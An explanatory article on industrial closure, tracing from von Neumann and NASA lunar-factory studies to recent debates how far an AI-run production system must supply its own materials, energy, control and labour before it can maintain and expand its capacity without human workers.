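# Industrial closure: how self-sufficient an AI-run production chain must be before machines can reproduce their own productive capacity

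## What it means for machines to reproduce their own productive capacity

Industrial closure is the degree to which a production system can make or gather everything it needs to build, run and repair itself. The idea comes from the theory of self-replicating machines, which mathematicians and engineers have studied since the 1940s. Since 2025, AI researchers have returned to it with a more practical question, which is whether AI-controlled machines could maintain and expand an industrial economy without human workers. Nobody has built such a system. Factories today get their machines, materials and power from other firms, all of which depend on people.

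### Behind one worn-out motor

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out. He was making a point about repair costs: nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week. But the same motor also shows how many industries it takes to make one part.

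A new motor needs copper wire for its coils. A mine digs the ore, a smelter and a refinery turn it into nearly pure copper, and a wire mill draws the copper into wire and insulates it. People supervise the trucks, fix the crushers and decide where to dig next. Lee argued that if the economy needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the last 1% of the work that the machines cannot do.

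Compact motors usually also contain strong permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals, which chemical plants must separate from one another before a furnace can make the magnet alloy. The motor's shaft turns on bearings. Bearing makers grind hardened steel to very fine tolerances on machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts (including the parts of other machine tools). A few chips switch the current, and they depend on the supply chain that Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, lists for computer hardware: high-purity quartz from specialised mines, silicon wafers, lithography machines that etch the wafers, and large buildings to house the finished hardware. Every stage uses electricity, so the list also includes power stations, whose generators have copper coils and bearings too.

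Tracing the equipment needed to make a machine never leads back to a first machine. Motors need bearings, bearings need grinding machines, and grinding machines need motors. Production can continue because existing machines make the next ones. The only inputs from outside this circle are natural resources, such as ore and sunlight, and human work. Machines can in principle gather the ore themselves, but it is much less clear whether they can do without the human work.

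### Capacity, wear and doubling time

A *production system* is the set of machines, plants, energy sources, transport and controllers whose self-sufficiency someone wants to judge. An *outside input* is something the system needs but cannot make or gather for itself. Whether a part or material is an outside input depends on the system's boundary. If the system is a robot factory that buys its motors, the motors are outside inputs. If the system also includes the motor works and the wire mill, the motors are no longer outside inputs, but the refined copper still is. Human labour and knowledge count as outside inputs wherever the boundary is, so a factory that bought nothing but relied on a night shift of technicians would still fall short of closure.

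*Productive capacity* is the stock of equipment, structures and controllers that determines how much the system can make in a year. It differs from output, since a car plant can make a million cars without adding any equipment of its own.

Productive capacity shrinks if nobody renews it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, part of an economic modelling series, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes that structures and pipelines mostly weather and corrode whether or not anyone uses them, while equipment with moving parts wears down roughly in proportion to what it produces. Official depreciation figures also include a good deal of obsolescence, where a machine still works but a better one exists. Running a robot-operated plant day and night therefore gets more out of each machine, but also wears out the robots' elbow motors faster.

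The arithmetic is simple. If a system has a stock of *K* machines, builds *B* new ones a year and loses a share *d* to wear, its stock grows each year by

*g* = *B*/*K* − *d*

and the *doubling time*, the time the stock takes to double, is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Take some invented figures. A system with 1,000 machines, a tenth of which wear out every year, must build 100 a year to stand still. If it builds 300, it grows by 20% a year and doubles in about 3.8 years. If its machines last twice as long, so that only a twentieth wear out, the same 300 give growth of 25% and a doubling time of about 3.1 years. At the other extreme, 1,000 robots that each last a week call for 52,000 replacements a year before the stock grows at all. Lee allows that even this might be tolerable if an AI-run society needed only a thousand robots. He thinks that it would need vastly more.

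A doubling time means little unless it's clear what is doubling. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, counts robots and other physical actuators, and estimates that the world's robots took six years to double most recently. Binder's series tracks the physical output of an entire economy. These two measures can grow at different rates. For example, the number of robots could double while the power grid and copper mines stayed the same size, leaving many of the new robots without power or materials.

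### One machine or many industries

Asking whether a machine can copy itself is of little use until someone specifies what it has to start from. A machine can fit the common picture of self-reproduction, in which it builds another like itself, while doing almost none of the work. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, describes a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour. There are now two working robots instead of one, so in some sense the robot has reproduced, but nearly all of the difficulty lay in making the neighbour, which the first robot had no part in. The study team concluded that reproduction lies on a continuum, from the fuse-inserter up to a machine that could assemble its copy out of chaos.

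Individual factories do not reproduce their own productive capacity. A bearing plant, for example, does not make other bearing plants. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, classes essentially all of today's industrial machinery as "productive nonreplicators", which make other things but never themselves.

But the classification no longer fits when the bearing plant is grouped with the steelworks, toolmakers, builders and power companies. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity; making machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics; and building a factory takes concrete, steel and machinery. Together these industries do make more bearing plants, and they have long renewed and expanded one another, with people at every stage. A group of industries that includes the firms that build assembly lines can also make more assembly lines. The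 stock objection to machine reproduction recorded in the NASA volume, that an assembly line can make cars but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line, therefore applies to cars but not to such a group.

Most current authors have in mind a collection of machines that reproduces itself collectively, rather than a single self-copying device. Forethought expects that individual robots probably will not be able to replicate, but that a whole array of actuators, spread over many factories that make parts for one another's machines, could do so collectively. Cotra considers a population of AI systems together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain it, and Binder considers an economy of about 400 industries. More speculatively, Cotra and Forethought both discuss microscopic machines that might each copy themselves as bacteria do, but neither treats them as the starting point.

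The choice of unit changes what counts as success. A collection of industries doesn't need to duplicate itself exactly. It can double its steelworks without expanding its railways, or replace copper windings with aluminium ones. In *Book Review*, which covers Freitas and Merkle's survey, Sipper (2005) reports a convention that reserves "replication" for exact copying and "reproduction" for copying with heritable variation, as in evolution. Neither sense quite fits an economy. Reproducing productive capacity means maintaining and then increasing the ability to produce, whatever form the equipment takes.

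The collective version is also more demanding, because the machines together must cover every trade needed to make the motor, whereas a lone machine supplied with ready-made parts only has to assemble them.

### From von Neumann to the present debate

Over time, designs for self-reproducing machines have largely moved toward cruder starting materials and larger reproducing units. Speculation about such machines goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Taylor, a historian of the field, treats as a central early source. Rigorous theory began with the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of the history that Taylor wrote with Alan Dorin, describes von Neumann's design. A building unit reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a control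 unit runs the two in order. When the tape describes the whole assembly, the assembly builds another like itself and gives it a copy of the tape.

Von Neumann's machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as material to copy, so it avoids the endless regress of containing a description of itself that contains a description of the description. This solved a problem of logic. In his informal physical version, the machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts and picks out the ones it needs. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that these parts are supplied ready-made and are fairly advanced. The design also left out fuel, energy and any means of self-maintenance, which now make up most of this subject.

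Edward F. Moore, another mathematician, proposed a machine that would make its own parts from raw materials. In *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956), the machine would sit on a seashore, extract materials from air, water and sand, refine them with energy from sunlight, and build a duplicate of itself. People could then harvest the growing population for materials such as magnesium. Moore thought the chemistry would be harder than the logic or mechanics. The electrical parts alone needed a conductor, an insulator and a ferromagnetic material (one that magnetises strongly, as iron does), roughly the materials needed for a motor, and the smelter would need a heat-resistant lining. He guessed that the design would take five or ten years and $50 million to $75 million if a short list of simply made materials was enough. Otherwise, it might take decades.

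Moore valued self-reproducing machines for their exponential growth. An ordinary factory produces goods at a constant rate, but a population that starts with one machine and doubles every year passes a billion after 30 years. He therefore made doubling time, allowing for machines that "die", the main criterion for choosing between designs. He thought doubling in six months or a year would be a great success, but a population that grew no faster than money at compound interest would be a poor investment.

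The 1980 NASA summer study shifted the focus from a single machine to a lunar factory. It gave the name "closure" to the problem of whether the system can supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs.

Researchers returned to the question in 2025 and 2026, this time without the lunar setting. In May 2025, Forethought published a note on an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more robot factories. Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting milestone in January 2026, and Binder's calculations followed later that year. All three start from the industry that already exists on Earth and ask what happens if the people leave it, rather than designing a compact replicator on paper.

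### Running, replacing, expanding

Discussions of self-sufficiency tend to run together three abilities that a system can have in different degrees.

A production system may be able to *keep running*, which takes energy, materials and competent control from one day to the next. A plant with a warehouse full of spare motors could do this for years without ever making a motor. It would stop when an essential part wore out and no spare remained. A month of operation with nobody inside is therefore some evidence about a factory's controls, but very little about its closure.

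The system may be able to *replace what wears out*. To do so, it needs some way to make, or make do without, every kind of thing it contains, including things that fail only once in 30 years. Repair makes replacement less frequent but does not remove the need for it. Replacing a robot's elbow motor, for example, requires a mine and a chip plant.

Aَ system may also be able to *expand*. If it can replace all its equipment, it already has the right kinds of machine for this, since a lathe that makes replacement parts can make additional ones, but their output may be too low. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* says that the present United States economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, compared with an economy built for the fastest possible growth. Expansion also involves work that upkeep seldom requires, such as opening new mines and building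 power stations.

An industry can meet one of these three demands without meeting the others. A robot industry that buys all its chips abroad can expand for years while unable to replace its own controllers, and it will look healthy until the deliveries stop. Cotra's definition separates the demands. Her AI population must first avoid powering down, which requires constant maintenance of the grid and buildings. It must then make more copies of itself, at first perhaps by running its software more efficiently and later by building more hardware. To keep growing by orders of magnitude, it must also find new materials and energy sources as the old ones run out. She says today's AI systems lack the capabilities for this.

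### Where AI comes in

Machines have long made other machines, but they have not made the workforce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that this is what limits physical growth. More factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them. By his account, people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remainder, which is reinvested, only replaces what has worn out.

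AI might change this in two steps. Software could first take over planning, scheduling, diagnosing faults and deciding where to dig, and then use robots to take over the physical labour as well. Binder supports the second step by arguing that competent control has long been scarcer than capable hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program each motion in advance. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If an AI could do the operator's job, existing kinds of hardware would be enough for much of the physical work. Binder adds that current AI systems are not close to the general ability his argument assumes.

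Lee is sceptical of robot hardware. He thinks human hands have denser touch sensors and finer movement than the humanoid robots now on sale, and a human body, given food and rest, works for decades and heals its own cuts. His argument is partly about wear, because a robot that replaces a technician has motors that the system must make and replace. The system can therefore supply its own labour only if robots last long enough, or cost little enough, to be worth their upkeep. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not yet useful mostly because their control is weak, and that better AI will fix this.

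The economist Charles I. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), treats production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links set the pace, so growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of those tasks. On that view, a system in which AI handles the planning and most of the manual work could still grow at close to the old rate, because the tasks left to people would hold it back.

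## Kinds of closure and how each is measured

A production system without human workers could fail to replace a worn-out elbow motor because it lacks copper, the power to smelt copper, or a controller able to run the coil-winding machine. Freitas and Merkle define a kind of closure for each of these requirements.

A system has *matter closure* if it can process materials in every way needed to build itself. It has *energy closure* if it can generate enough energy for that work, in the right forms. A solar farm may produce enough electricity over a year but still be unable to power a furnace at night. It has *information closure* if it can command and control every process involved. *Closure* without qualification means all three, and a system that still needs some outside inputs has *partial closure*.

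*Parts closure* checks the matter side in detail. A factory has it if the factory could make every one of its own parts, down to the last screw. According to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, the computer scientist Michael Arbib knew this in the 1960s as the "fixed point problem of components". In mathematics, a fixed point is an input that a function returns unchanged. Here, the input is the list of parts that go into the factory, and the factory has to produce the same list of parts.

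As with the fuse-inserting robot, the answer depends on what the factory starts with. Friedman (1996), in *The Space Studies Institute View on Self-Replication*, wanted machines for space settlement that could copy themselves from minerals or even elements. He judged this enormously harder than copying from ready-made subassemblies. He added that machines could cannibalise other machines, which might maintain a population but could not make it grow.

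*Vitamin parts* are the small share that a mostly self-sufficient system must still get from outside. The name comes from vitamin C, which humans must get from food, although most other vertebrates make their own. Vitamin parts are typically light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Merkle note that humans would not count as self-replicating if the term required 100% closure.

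A closed production system can take in sunlight and ore and give off heat and slag. Freitas and Gilbreath count it as closed because these flows are local and the system can manage them without outside help. An isolated system in physics, by contrast, exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings, and its total entropy (roughly, its disorder) cannot fall. Turning scattered ore into motors creates order, so a machine must use up useful energy and give off waste heat to do it. In a perfectly insulated box, it could build copies only until its stored fuel ran out.

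*The Next Evolution*, from the same history, points out that, strictly speaking, nothing reproduces entirely by itself. It concludes that a machine can be simpler if its environment does more of the work. In 1967 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called this environment the *Rahmen* (frame), meaning all the external facilities that supply a self-reproducing system's inputs and receive its outputs. He judged a machine's autonomy by how complex a frame it needed.

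### Every part, enough parts, soon enough

The NASA summer study defined three tests for closure: whether the system can make every part (qualitative), whether it can make enough of them (quantitative), and whether it can make them fast enough (throughput).

A hypothetical factory contains 10,000 bearings and one grinding machine to finish them. The grinder can finish every size of bearing in the factory, including its own, so the factory passes the qualitative test for bearings. But it fails the quantitative test, because the grinder wears out after 8,000 bearings, 2,000 short of a full copy. Adding a second grinder, which itself contains 50 bearings, raises the requirement to 10,050 and the number the factory can make to 16,000. Each grinder finishes only ten bearings a day, however, so the pair would take 503 days. The NASA team wanted its lunar factory to copy itself in one year, and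 this factory would fail a throughput test based on that standard. A third grinder raises the requirement to 10,100 bearings but cuts the time to 337 days, which is within the one-year limit.

A one-year deadline is a choice, and one remedy in the NASA procedure is to allow more time. Upkeep is less flexible because the deadline depends on how quickly parts wear out. If more than 30 of the factory's bearings fail each day, its three grinders can't replace them fast enough.

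Adding grinders works here because each one makes far more bearings than it contains. In general, a new machine may bring in kinds of part that the factory can't yet make, and these call for further machines. Freitas and Merkle compare the problem to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, where every correction changes the count. Freitas and Gilbreath give the condition under which the process ends. If making each part adds, on average, *m* new parts to the list, then a list of *N* parts grows to

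*N*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *N*/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is less than 1. With 1,000 parts at the start, *m* = 0.5 gives a final list of 2,000 and *m* = 0.9 gives 10,000. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

There is some reason to expect that it ends. The NASA volume presents von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's argument that all existing machines consist of a finite number of parts, many of them common things like shafts, motors and wiring, and that one machine can make many kinds of part. This is true, but a finite list can still be extremely long, and the study team admitted that it did not know the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

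### One robot, four closure fractions

A *closure fraction* is the share of a system's needs that the system meets itself. Designers of lunar factories mostly measured it by mass, which makes sense when the missing items must be launched by rocket. The NASA volume uses the complementary figure, the *Tukey ratio*, which is the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of all inputs needed for self-replication over the same period. A fully closed system has a Tukey ratio of zero. The estimates of 90–96% closure in the space literature are also shares of factory mass.

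Closure by mass is a poor guide to most other measures of closure. Suppose a system builds a one-tonne digging robot. It makes the metal parts and motors itself, buys the bearings and electronics, and relies on human technicians for final assembly. All the figures below are invented, and the last column counts the hours the work would take at a human pace, whether people or machines do it.

| Item | Source | Mass (kg) | Number of parts | Value ($) | Labour (hours) |
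|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and castings | The system | 800 | 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Motors and wiring | The system | 190 | 500 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Bearings | Outside | 8 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chips and sensors | Outside | 2 | 350 | 8,000 | 70 |
| Final assembly and testing | Human technicians | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 40 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| **Closure fraction** | | **99%** | **60%** | **45%** | **40%** |

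The same robot is 99% closed by mass but 40% closed by labour hours. The technicians add no mass or parts, so a system could score 100% by mass and by part count while people did all of the work.

Even closure by number of parts depends on whether one counts individual parts or kinds of part. If the 600 home-made parts come in 60 kinds, because most of them are identical screws, and the 400 bought parts come in 140 kinds, the system makes only 30% of the kinds of part it needs. The fractions can also change when the system's abilities don't. Adding a tonne of home-made iron ballast to the robot raises closure by mass to 99.5%. If the price of chips and sensors doubles, closure by value falls to 32%.

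The right measure therefore depends on the question. Mass is the right measure for freight. The number of kinds of part roughly indicates how many manufacturing processes the system lacks, value shows how much it must sell to pay for its purchases, and labour hours show how many people it still needs. None of these measures shows whether the robot can work without the missing 2 kg of chips and sensors.

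The table also leaves out the equipment that makes the parts. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's observation that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment, a ratio they put at roughly 35,000 to one. Making the chips within the system, rather than importing them, could therefore mean adding a plant that weighs far more than the robot. Friedman thought this was why microelectronics came first on everybody's list of vitamin parts.

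### River Rouge and a robot factory

Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, begun in 1918, resembled a closed factory. Ships and barges brought iron ore, limestone, lumber and coal from Ford's own mines, quarries, mills and coalfields. The plant made its own iron, steel, glass and engines, and moved materials on a 100-mile internal railway. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in fabricating and assembling automobile parts, but they give no parts count to support the figure.

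But this is closure for the car. The finished products they list are cars, tractors and submarine chasers for the Navy, not blast furnaces or stamping presses. To find out whether River Rouge could make another River Rouge, one would have to check the plant's parts instead of the car's. Under their classification, which puts nearly all present-day factories among the "productive nonreplicators", it could not. A plant that owns its supply chain back to the ore can still stop when a press wears out, if only another firm can make the replacement.

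In 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu FANUC announced a factory near Lake Yamanaka in which industrial robots would make other industrial robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the plan, which called for only 100 supervisors and a first-year output of about $70 million. The product would be the same kind of machine as some of the factory's own equipment, but a robot factory also needs a building, steel, chips, electricity and, in this case, the 100 supervisors.

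### Factories with people at the controls

Suppose robots on the Moon make every part of their factory from lunar soil while operators on Earth steer them by radio. The factory has matter closure and may have energy closure, but it lacks information closure if the system's boundary includes only the lunar site. Freitas and Merkle use a nearly identical case as their example of partial information closure. But they also call an economy that produces all of its own structure "self-replicating", whether people control it remotely or it runs autonomously. These statements are consistent only if "self-replicating" refers to the physical structure alone, in which case a self-replicating system need not be closed.

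Zuse suspected that the most practical design would keep control outside the machine, in the frame, but he conceded that this raised the question of how far the machine would then be replicating itself. Friedman wanted scientists on Earth to keep the "genetic" information for space factories and broadcast it to them. Freitas and Merkle see a safety advantage in such broadcasting, because operators can cut off instructions the machines need. They also describe a halfway arrangement in which an on-site computer handles routine work and people only supervise. The factory might then need very few hours of human labour, but it would still depend on them.

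Evan Malone, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, asked whether a factory in which people carry out an AI's commands is more or less self-replicating than one in which robots carry out people's commands. Neither factory is closed, because the first needs people for manual labor and the second needs them for control. Both would stop if those people stopped working, even if they worked remotely.

### Does American industry prove that full closure is possible?

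Freitas and Merkle find no logical obstacle to 100% closure, and they think Friedman has already proved it possible for factories with human operators. Friedman argues that all the factories in the United States together make useful products and can clearly make more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Freitas and Merkle conclude that complete closure of materials and energy is possible.

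One objection is that this economy includes humans and would soon cease to exist if they stopped having children. The authors reply that if medicine eliminated ageing, an economy of people who never reproduced could last indefinitely. They also argue that an economy that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating no matter who or what controls it.

Both replies still leave the economy dependent on people. If workers never aged, the economy wouldn't need new ones, but it would still need those it had, and a fixed workforce would eventually limit how many factories it could staff. The point about control settles what to call such an economy, but not whether machines could run it. In a longer version of the argument, which Freitas and Merkle also reproduce, Friedman himself limited the proof to cases with human intervention. He said there was no proof so far for the case without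 it, except the analogy with biology.

Imports cause a separate problem. American factories use foreign minerals, components and machine tools, so part of the answer to Friedman's rhetorical question is that they came from abroad. If the boundary is the national border, American industry does not have matter closure, although it might be able to make some of the things it now finds cheaper to buy. Drawing the boundary around the whole world solves this, because the world economy imports nothing. But the proof then applies to an industrial system as large as the world's, with billions of people inside it, and does not support the claim that any smaller set of factories could be closed.

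### Computer viruses and the control of factories

For information closure, Freitas and Merkle cite a different existence proof, the tens of thousands of kinds of computer virus that copy themselves without supervision, along with artificial-life programs. A virus contains a complete description of itself, but the host computer does the copying, and people built that computer and keep it powered. Freitas and Merkle also cite a definition that treats biological viruses as indirect replicators because they need a host, and computer viruses need one too.

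The descriptions also differ greatly in size. Freitas and Merkle say that the description of a self-replicating system often takes less than a million bits, whereas NASA estimated that the lunar factory would need 272 billion bits to describe it and about 16 billion to operate it. The 272 billion bits come to 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card, but using that information is harder than storing it. Some writers separate *descriptive* information closure, in which a system holds a full description of itself, from *process-control* closure, in which it can also direct all the work. Viruses are good evidence that an artificial system can have descriptive closure, but poor evidence about running a smelter, where the grade of the ore varies, linings crack and the controller must correct faults that no description of the plant lists in advance.

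### Closure, autarky and profit

Industrial closure differs from economic autarky. A country with complete autarky trades with nobody, but its industry is not closed if its factories employ millions of people. A closed system can spread over a dozen countries and ship goods between them. Autarky also covers whatever the population consumes, such as coffee, whereas closure covers only what the production system needs to build, run and repair itself.

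Nor does closure have to pay. The NASA volume puts a price on the last few percent with the *extraction ratio*, the number of kilograms of lunar soil that a factory must process for each kilogram of its own structure. For a single element this is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. In its data, lunar soil is 13.2% iron but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. Suppose that a factory is half iron and 1% copper. It must process about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of factory to get its iron, and about 750 kg to get its copper. If it stopped at 5 kg and its other elements were all plentiful, it would be 99% closed by mass and would have almost no copper for motor windings.

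The team's estimates follow this pattern. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry uses would reach full closure only at 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram, while a simplified lunar design using 18 elements would reach it at 45 kg. Both would pass 90% closure between 2 kg and 14 kg. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might well be cheaper to settle for 90–95% and ship the rest as vitamin parts.

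Firms on Earth make the same choice when they buy chips instead of building a chip plant. Trade would usually be cheaper even if closure were technically possible, so the absence of closed factories is weak evidence that it is impossible. But a factory can buy missing parts only if someone sells them. Without a supplier, the lunar factory would have to dig its 750 kg of soil, redesign its motors to use another metal, or stop making motors.

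## Why growth may depend on crossing a threshold of closure

The threshold argument generalises from cases like the lunar factory without copper. It says that a production system cannot keep growing until it has closed the last gaps in what it makes, however small they are. The argument has three premises:

- Some inputs are essential, so the system cannot build or repair its machines without them.
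- The system cannot make these inputs itself.
- The outside supply of them has a limit, or could stop.

If all of this is true, growth eventually stops. Freitas and Merkle similarly say that a partially closed system cannot replicate if it doesn't receive some vital matter, energy or information from outside.

The argument is valid, but "sooner or later" could be a long time. If machines need only a trace of the missing input, even a small supply could last through enormous growth. The premises can also fail. Engineers may find a substitute, the system may build a plant to make the missing input (though that plant will need inputs of its own), or a warehouse or trading partner may continue to supply the input.

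### Essential for which design?

Whether an input is essential depends on the design. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers several materials that a growing economy might run short of, including copper. Aluminium has 61% of copper's conductivity for the same cross-section, so an aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to match a copper one, though it weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are roughly 1.3 times larger and heavier. A robot with such a motor in its elbow would need a bigger elbow, but it would still work. The switch also replaces some of the demand for mining with demand for electricity, because smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours.

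Cobalt is easier to avoid than dysprosium, since one common type of lithium battery contains none. Dysprosium is a rare-earth metal that makes up 2–4% of the mass of magnets that have to work at high temperatures, and it occurs in ore alongside much larger amounts of other rare earths. To get enough of it, a system could mine far more ore than it otherwise needed and discard the surplus.

These examples all involve materials, so we can infer little from them about chips or skilled repair. A motor can still run with a poorer conductor, but a robot can't work without a controller.

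The Allies tested something close to the threshold argument on Germany in the Second World War. According to the military writer John T. Correll, British and American planners in 1943 identified ball bearings as a bottleneck whose destruction could disrupt war production. Bombers then attacked the bearing plants, with heavy losses. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who worked on the American survey of the results, recalls in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* (2024) that the raids caused the Germans no lasting difficulty. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* partly explains why. Germany had partly demobilised after the fall of France in 1940 and did not fully mobilise again until late 1944, so its industry had spare capacity.

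So it is easy to overrate a bottleneck, but Germany had its own bearing plants and people who knew how to run them, while the threshold argument is about systems that never had such plants. An economy built for the fastest possible growth would also have less slack than Germany did, because it would already be putting everything it could into new machines.

### What a stockpile buys

Suppose that the system does need the input and can't make it, but has some in store. If the system makes a fraction *c* of each unit of product, the remaining 1 − *c* consists of vitamin parts. A stock *M* of vitamin parts is then enough for

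total product = *M*/(1 − *c*)

One tonne of vitamin parts supports 10 tonnes of machinery at 90% closure, 25 tonnes at 96% and 100 tonnes at 99%. Discussing freight for solar cell production on the Moon, Friedman observed that if 96% closure were attainable, rockets would have to carry only one twenty-fifth as much material. Freitas and Merkle note that the estimates of 90–96% come from studies of non-replicating systems designed for specific manufacturing jobs in space.

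No value of *c* below 100% is special in the formula. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the product, and so does going from 99% to 99.5%.

The formula treats vitamin parts as a single substance, so it can overestimate how many machines can be built. Each of the hypothetical one-tonne digging robots, 99% closed by mass, contains 8 kg of bought bearings and 2 kg of bought chips and sensors. With 8 tonnes of bearings and 1 tonne of chips and sensors in stock, the formula gives 900 robots. But the chips and sensors run out after 500, leaving half the bearings unused.

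Replacing worn-out machinery also uses up the store of vitamin parts, but a store can maintain a system for much longer than it can support rapid growth. For example, if a system has 10,000 tonnes of machinery, a tenth of which wears out each year, and 1,000 tonnes of vitamin parts, then at 96% closure it can make 25,000 tonnes of machinery before the parts run out. The parts would last 25 years if the system only replaced what wore out, but less than two if it doubled its machinery every year. At 99% closure, they would last 100 years with replacement alone, but only a little over three with annual doubling, because each doubling takes about twice as many parts as the one before.

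### A fixed delivery every year

Regular deliveries work differently. Suppose that a system can add 100% of its capital each year if it has enough vitamin parts, that 10% of its capital wears out yearly, and that one unit of vitamin parts arrives each year. If these parts are 4% of each new unit of capital, the system can build at most 25 units a year. Its capital stops growing once 25 units also wear out each year, which happens at 250 units. If vitamin parts are only 1% of each new unit, the system can build up to 100 units a year, and its capital levels off at 1,000. In general,

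ceiling = *F*/(*v* × *d*)

where *F* is the yearly delivery, *v* is the vitamin share of new capital and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Machines that last twice as long double the ceiling, just as halving the vitamin share does. If the vitamin share is zero, there is no such ceiling, although the system may still run into others, such as a shortage of land or ore.

Starting from one unit of capital, the three systems develop as follows.

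| Vitamin share of new capital | Capital after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 117 | 204 | 250 |
| 1% | 25 | 328 | 766 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 25 | 613 | about 376,000 | no ceiling from vitamin parts |

For the first five years, both systems grow by 90% a year, so nobody could tell from their growth which one was closed. The shortage appears only when the system that relies on deliveries has become large compared with them.

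If deliveries stop, the systems with vitamin shares of 4% and 1% can't build anything more once their stock of parts runs out. Their capital then shrinks by 10% a year and halves in about seven years. The system with the 1% share starts with more capital but declines at the same rate. Both might lose output faster than capital, since one failed power station can idle many working machines.

### When suppliers can grow too

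Fixed deliveries are a restrictive assumption. A system that sells some of its output can buy more vitamin parts as it grows, and rising prices give suppliers a reason to expand. Trade can therefore make the missing input an ordinary cost instead of a barrier, as chips are for any manufacturer that buys them.

But this works only as long as the suppliers keep up. If their deliveries grow by 3% a year, the system's capital will eventually grow by 3% a year, even though its machines could nearly double it. The system could grow faster than those deliveries only by reducing the amount of vitamin parts in each machine.

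A 1993 lunar factory study in *Space Solar Power Review* (Vol 12 Num 3&4) shows how fast the need for supplies from Earth would grow. Each factory takes three months to make a 25-tonne copy of itself, using 22.5 tonnes of lunar material and 2.5 tonnes from Earth. If every factory keeps copying itself, *n* rounds produce 2ⁿ − 1 copies, which require 2.5 × (2ⁿ − 1) tonnes from Earth. That comes to 37.5 tonnes after one year and about 638 tonnes after two, and the next three months alone would take another 640 tonnes. Because supplies would arrive on separate flights, the study also had to check that the equipment already sent would keep the factories copying until the next flight.

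### Making more than the system uses up

A fully closed system would make every kind of input it needs and so would not depend on suppliers, but it could grow only if it also produced more than it used up. This is obvious for a single good, since a farm that sows a tonne of grain must harvest more than a tonne to expand. The condition is much harder to see when several industries use one another's products.

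The philosopher David Hawkins and the social scientist Herbert Simon published the general test in 1949. According to *David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions* (Parys, 2021), Hawkins had published a faulty condition the year before, and four future Nobel laureates read his paper without noticing the error. Simon then found a counterexample and proposed a joint note.

Take an economy with two industries, steel and electric power, and measure each product in any convenient unit. Making one unit of steel uses 0.2 units of steel and 0.6 units of power. Making one unit of power uses 0.3 units of power and 0.5 units of steel. The economy is viable, in the sense that it can produce a surplus of both goods, if

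(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) > 0.5 × 0.6

The left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.30, so it passes. The left side reflects how much of each product remains after its own industry has taken what it needs, and the right side reflects how much the industries take from each other.

Hawkins later suggested looking at viability another way, by counting how much of one good goes into making a unit of itself, directly and through other goods. A unit of steel directly takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.6 units of power. To deliver that much power, the power industry must generate about 0.86 units, because it uses some of its own output, and this requires 0.43 units of steel. The total is 0.63 units of steel for each unit produced, which leaves a surplus.

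Suppose that a unit of power took 1.0 units of steel instead of 0.5. The right side of the inequality rises to 0.60, above 0.56, and the economy is no longer viable. Each unit of steel now takes 1.06 units of steel by Hawkins's count. Producing more steel doesn't help, because the extra steel needs extra power, which needs still more steel. The economy still makes the same kinds of goods, but it can continue only with ongoing supplies from outside.

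With more industries, the test has to cover every possible group of them. In a letter to Simon, Hawkins explained that any group must be able to meet at least the demands its members make on one another. Ten industries form 1,023 such groups, but a shorter version of the test needs only ten calculations.

Lee's doubt about whether robots are worth their upkeep can be restated as a doubt about whether they pass this test, since adding robots that fail it makes a labour shortage worse. The assumptions behind the mathematics include fixed proportions of inputs and one product per industry (Nikaido, 2018, *Hawkins–Simon Conditions*), so a real economy that failed the test might pass it after changing its production methods.

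### Wear and the von Neumann growth rate

The steel and power example so far includes only what the industries use up as they run. Steelworks and power stations also wear out, and the system must replace them before it can expand.

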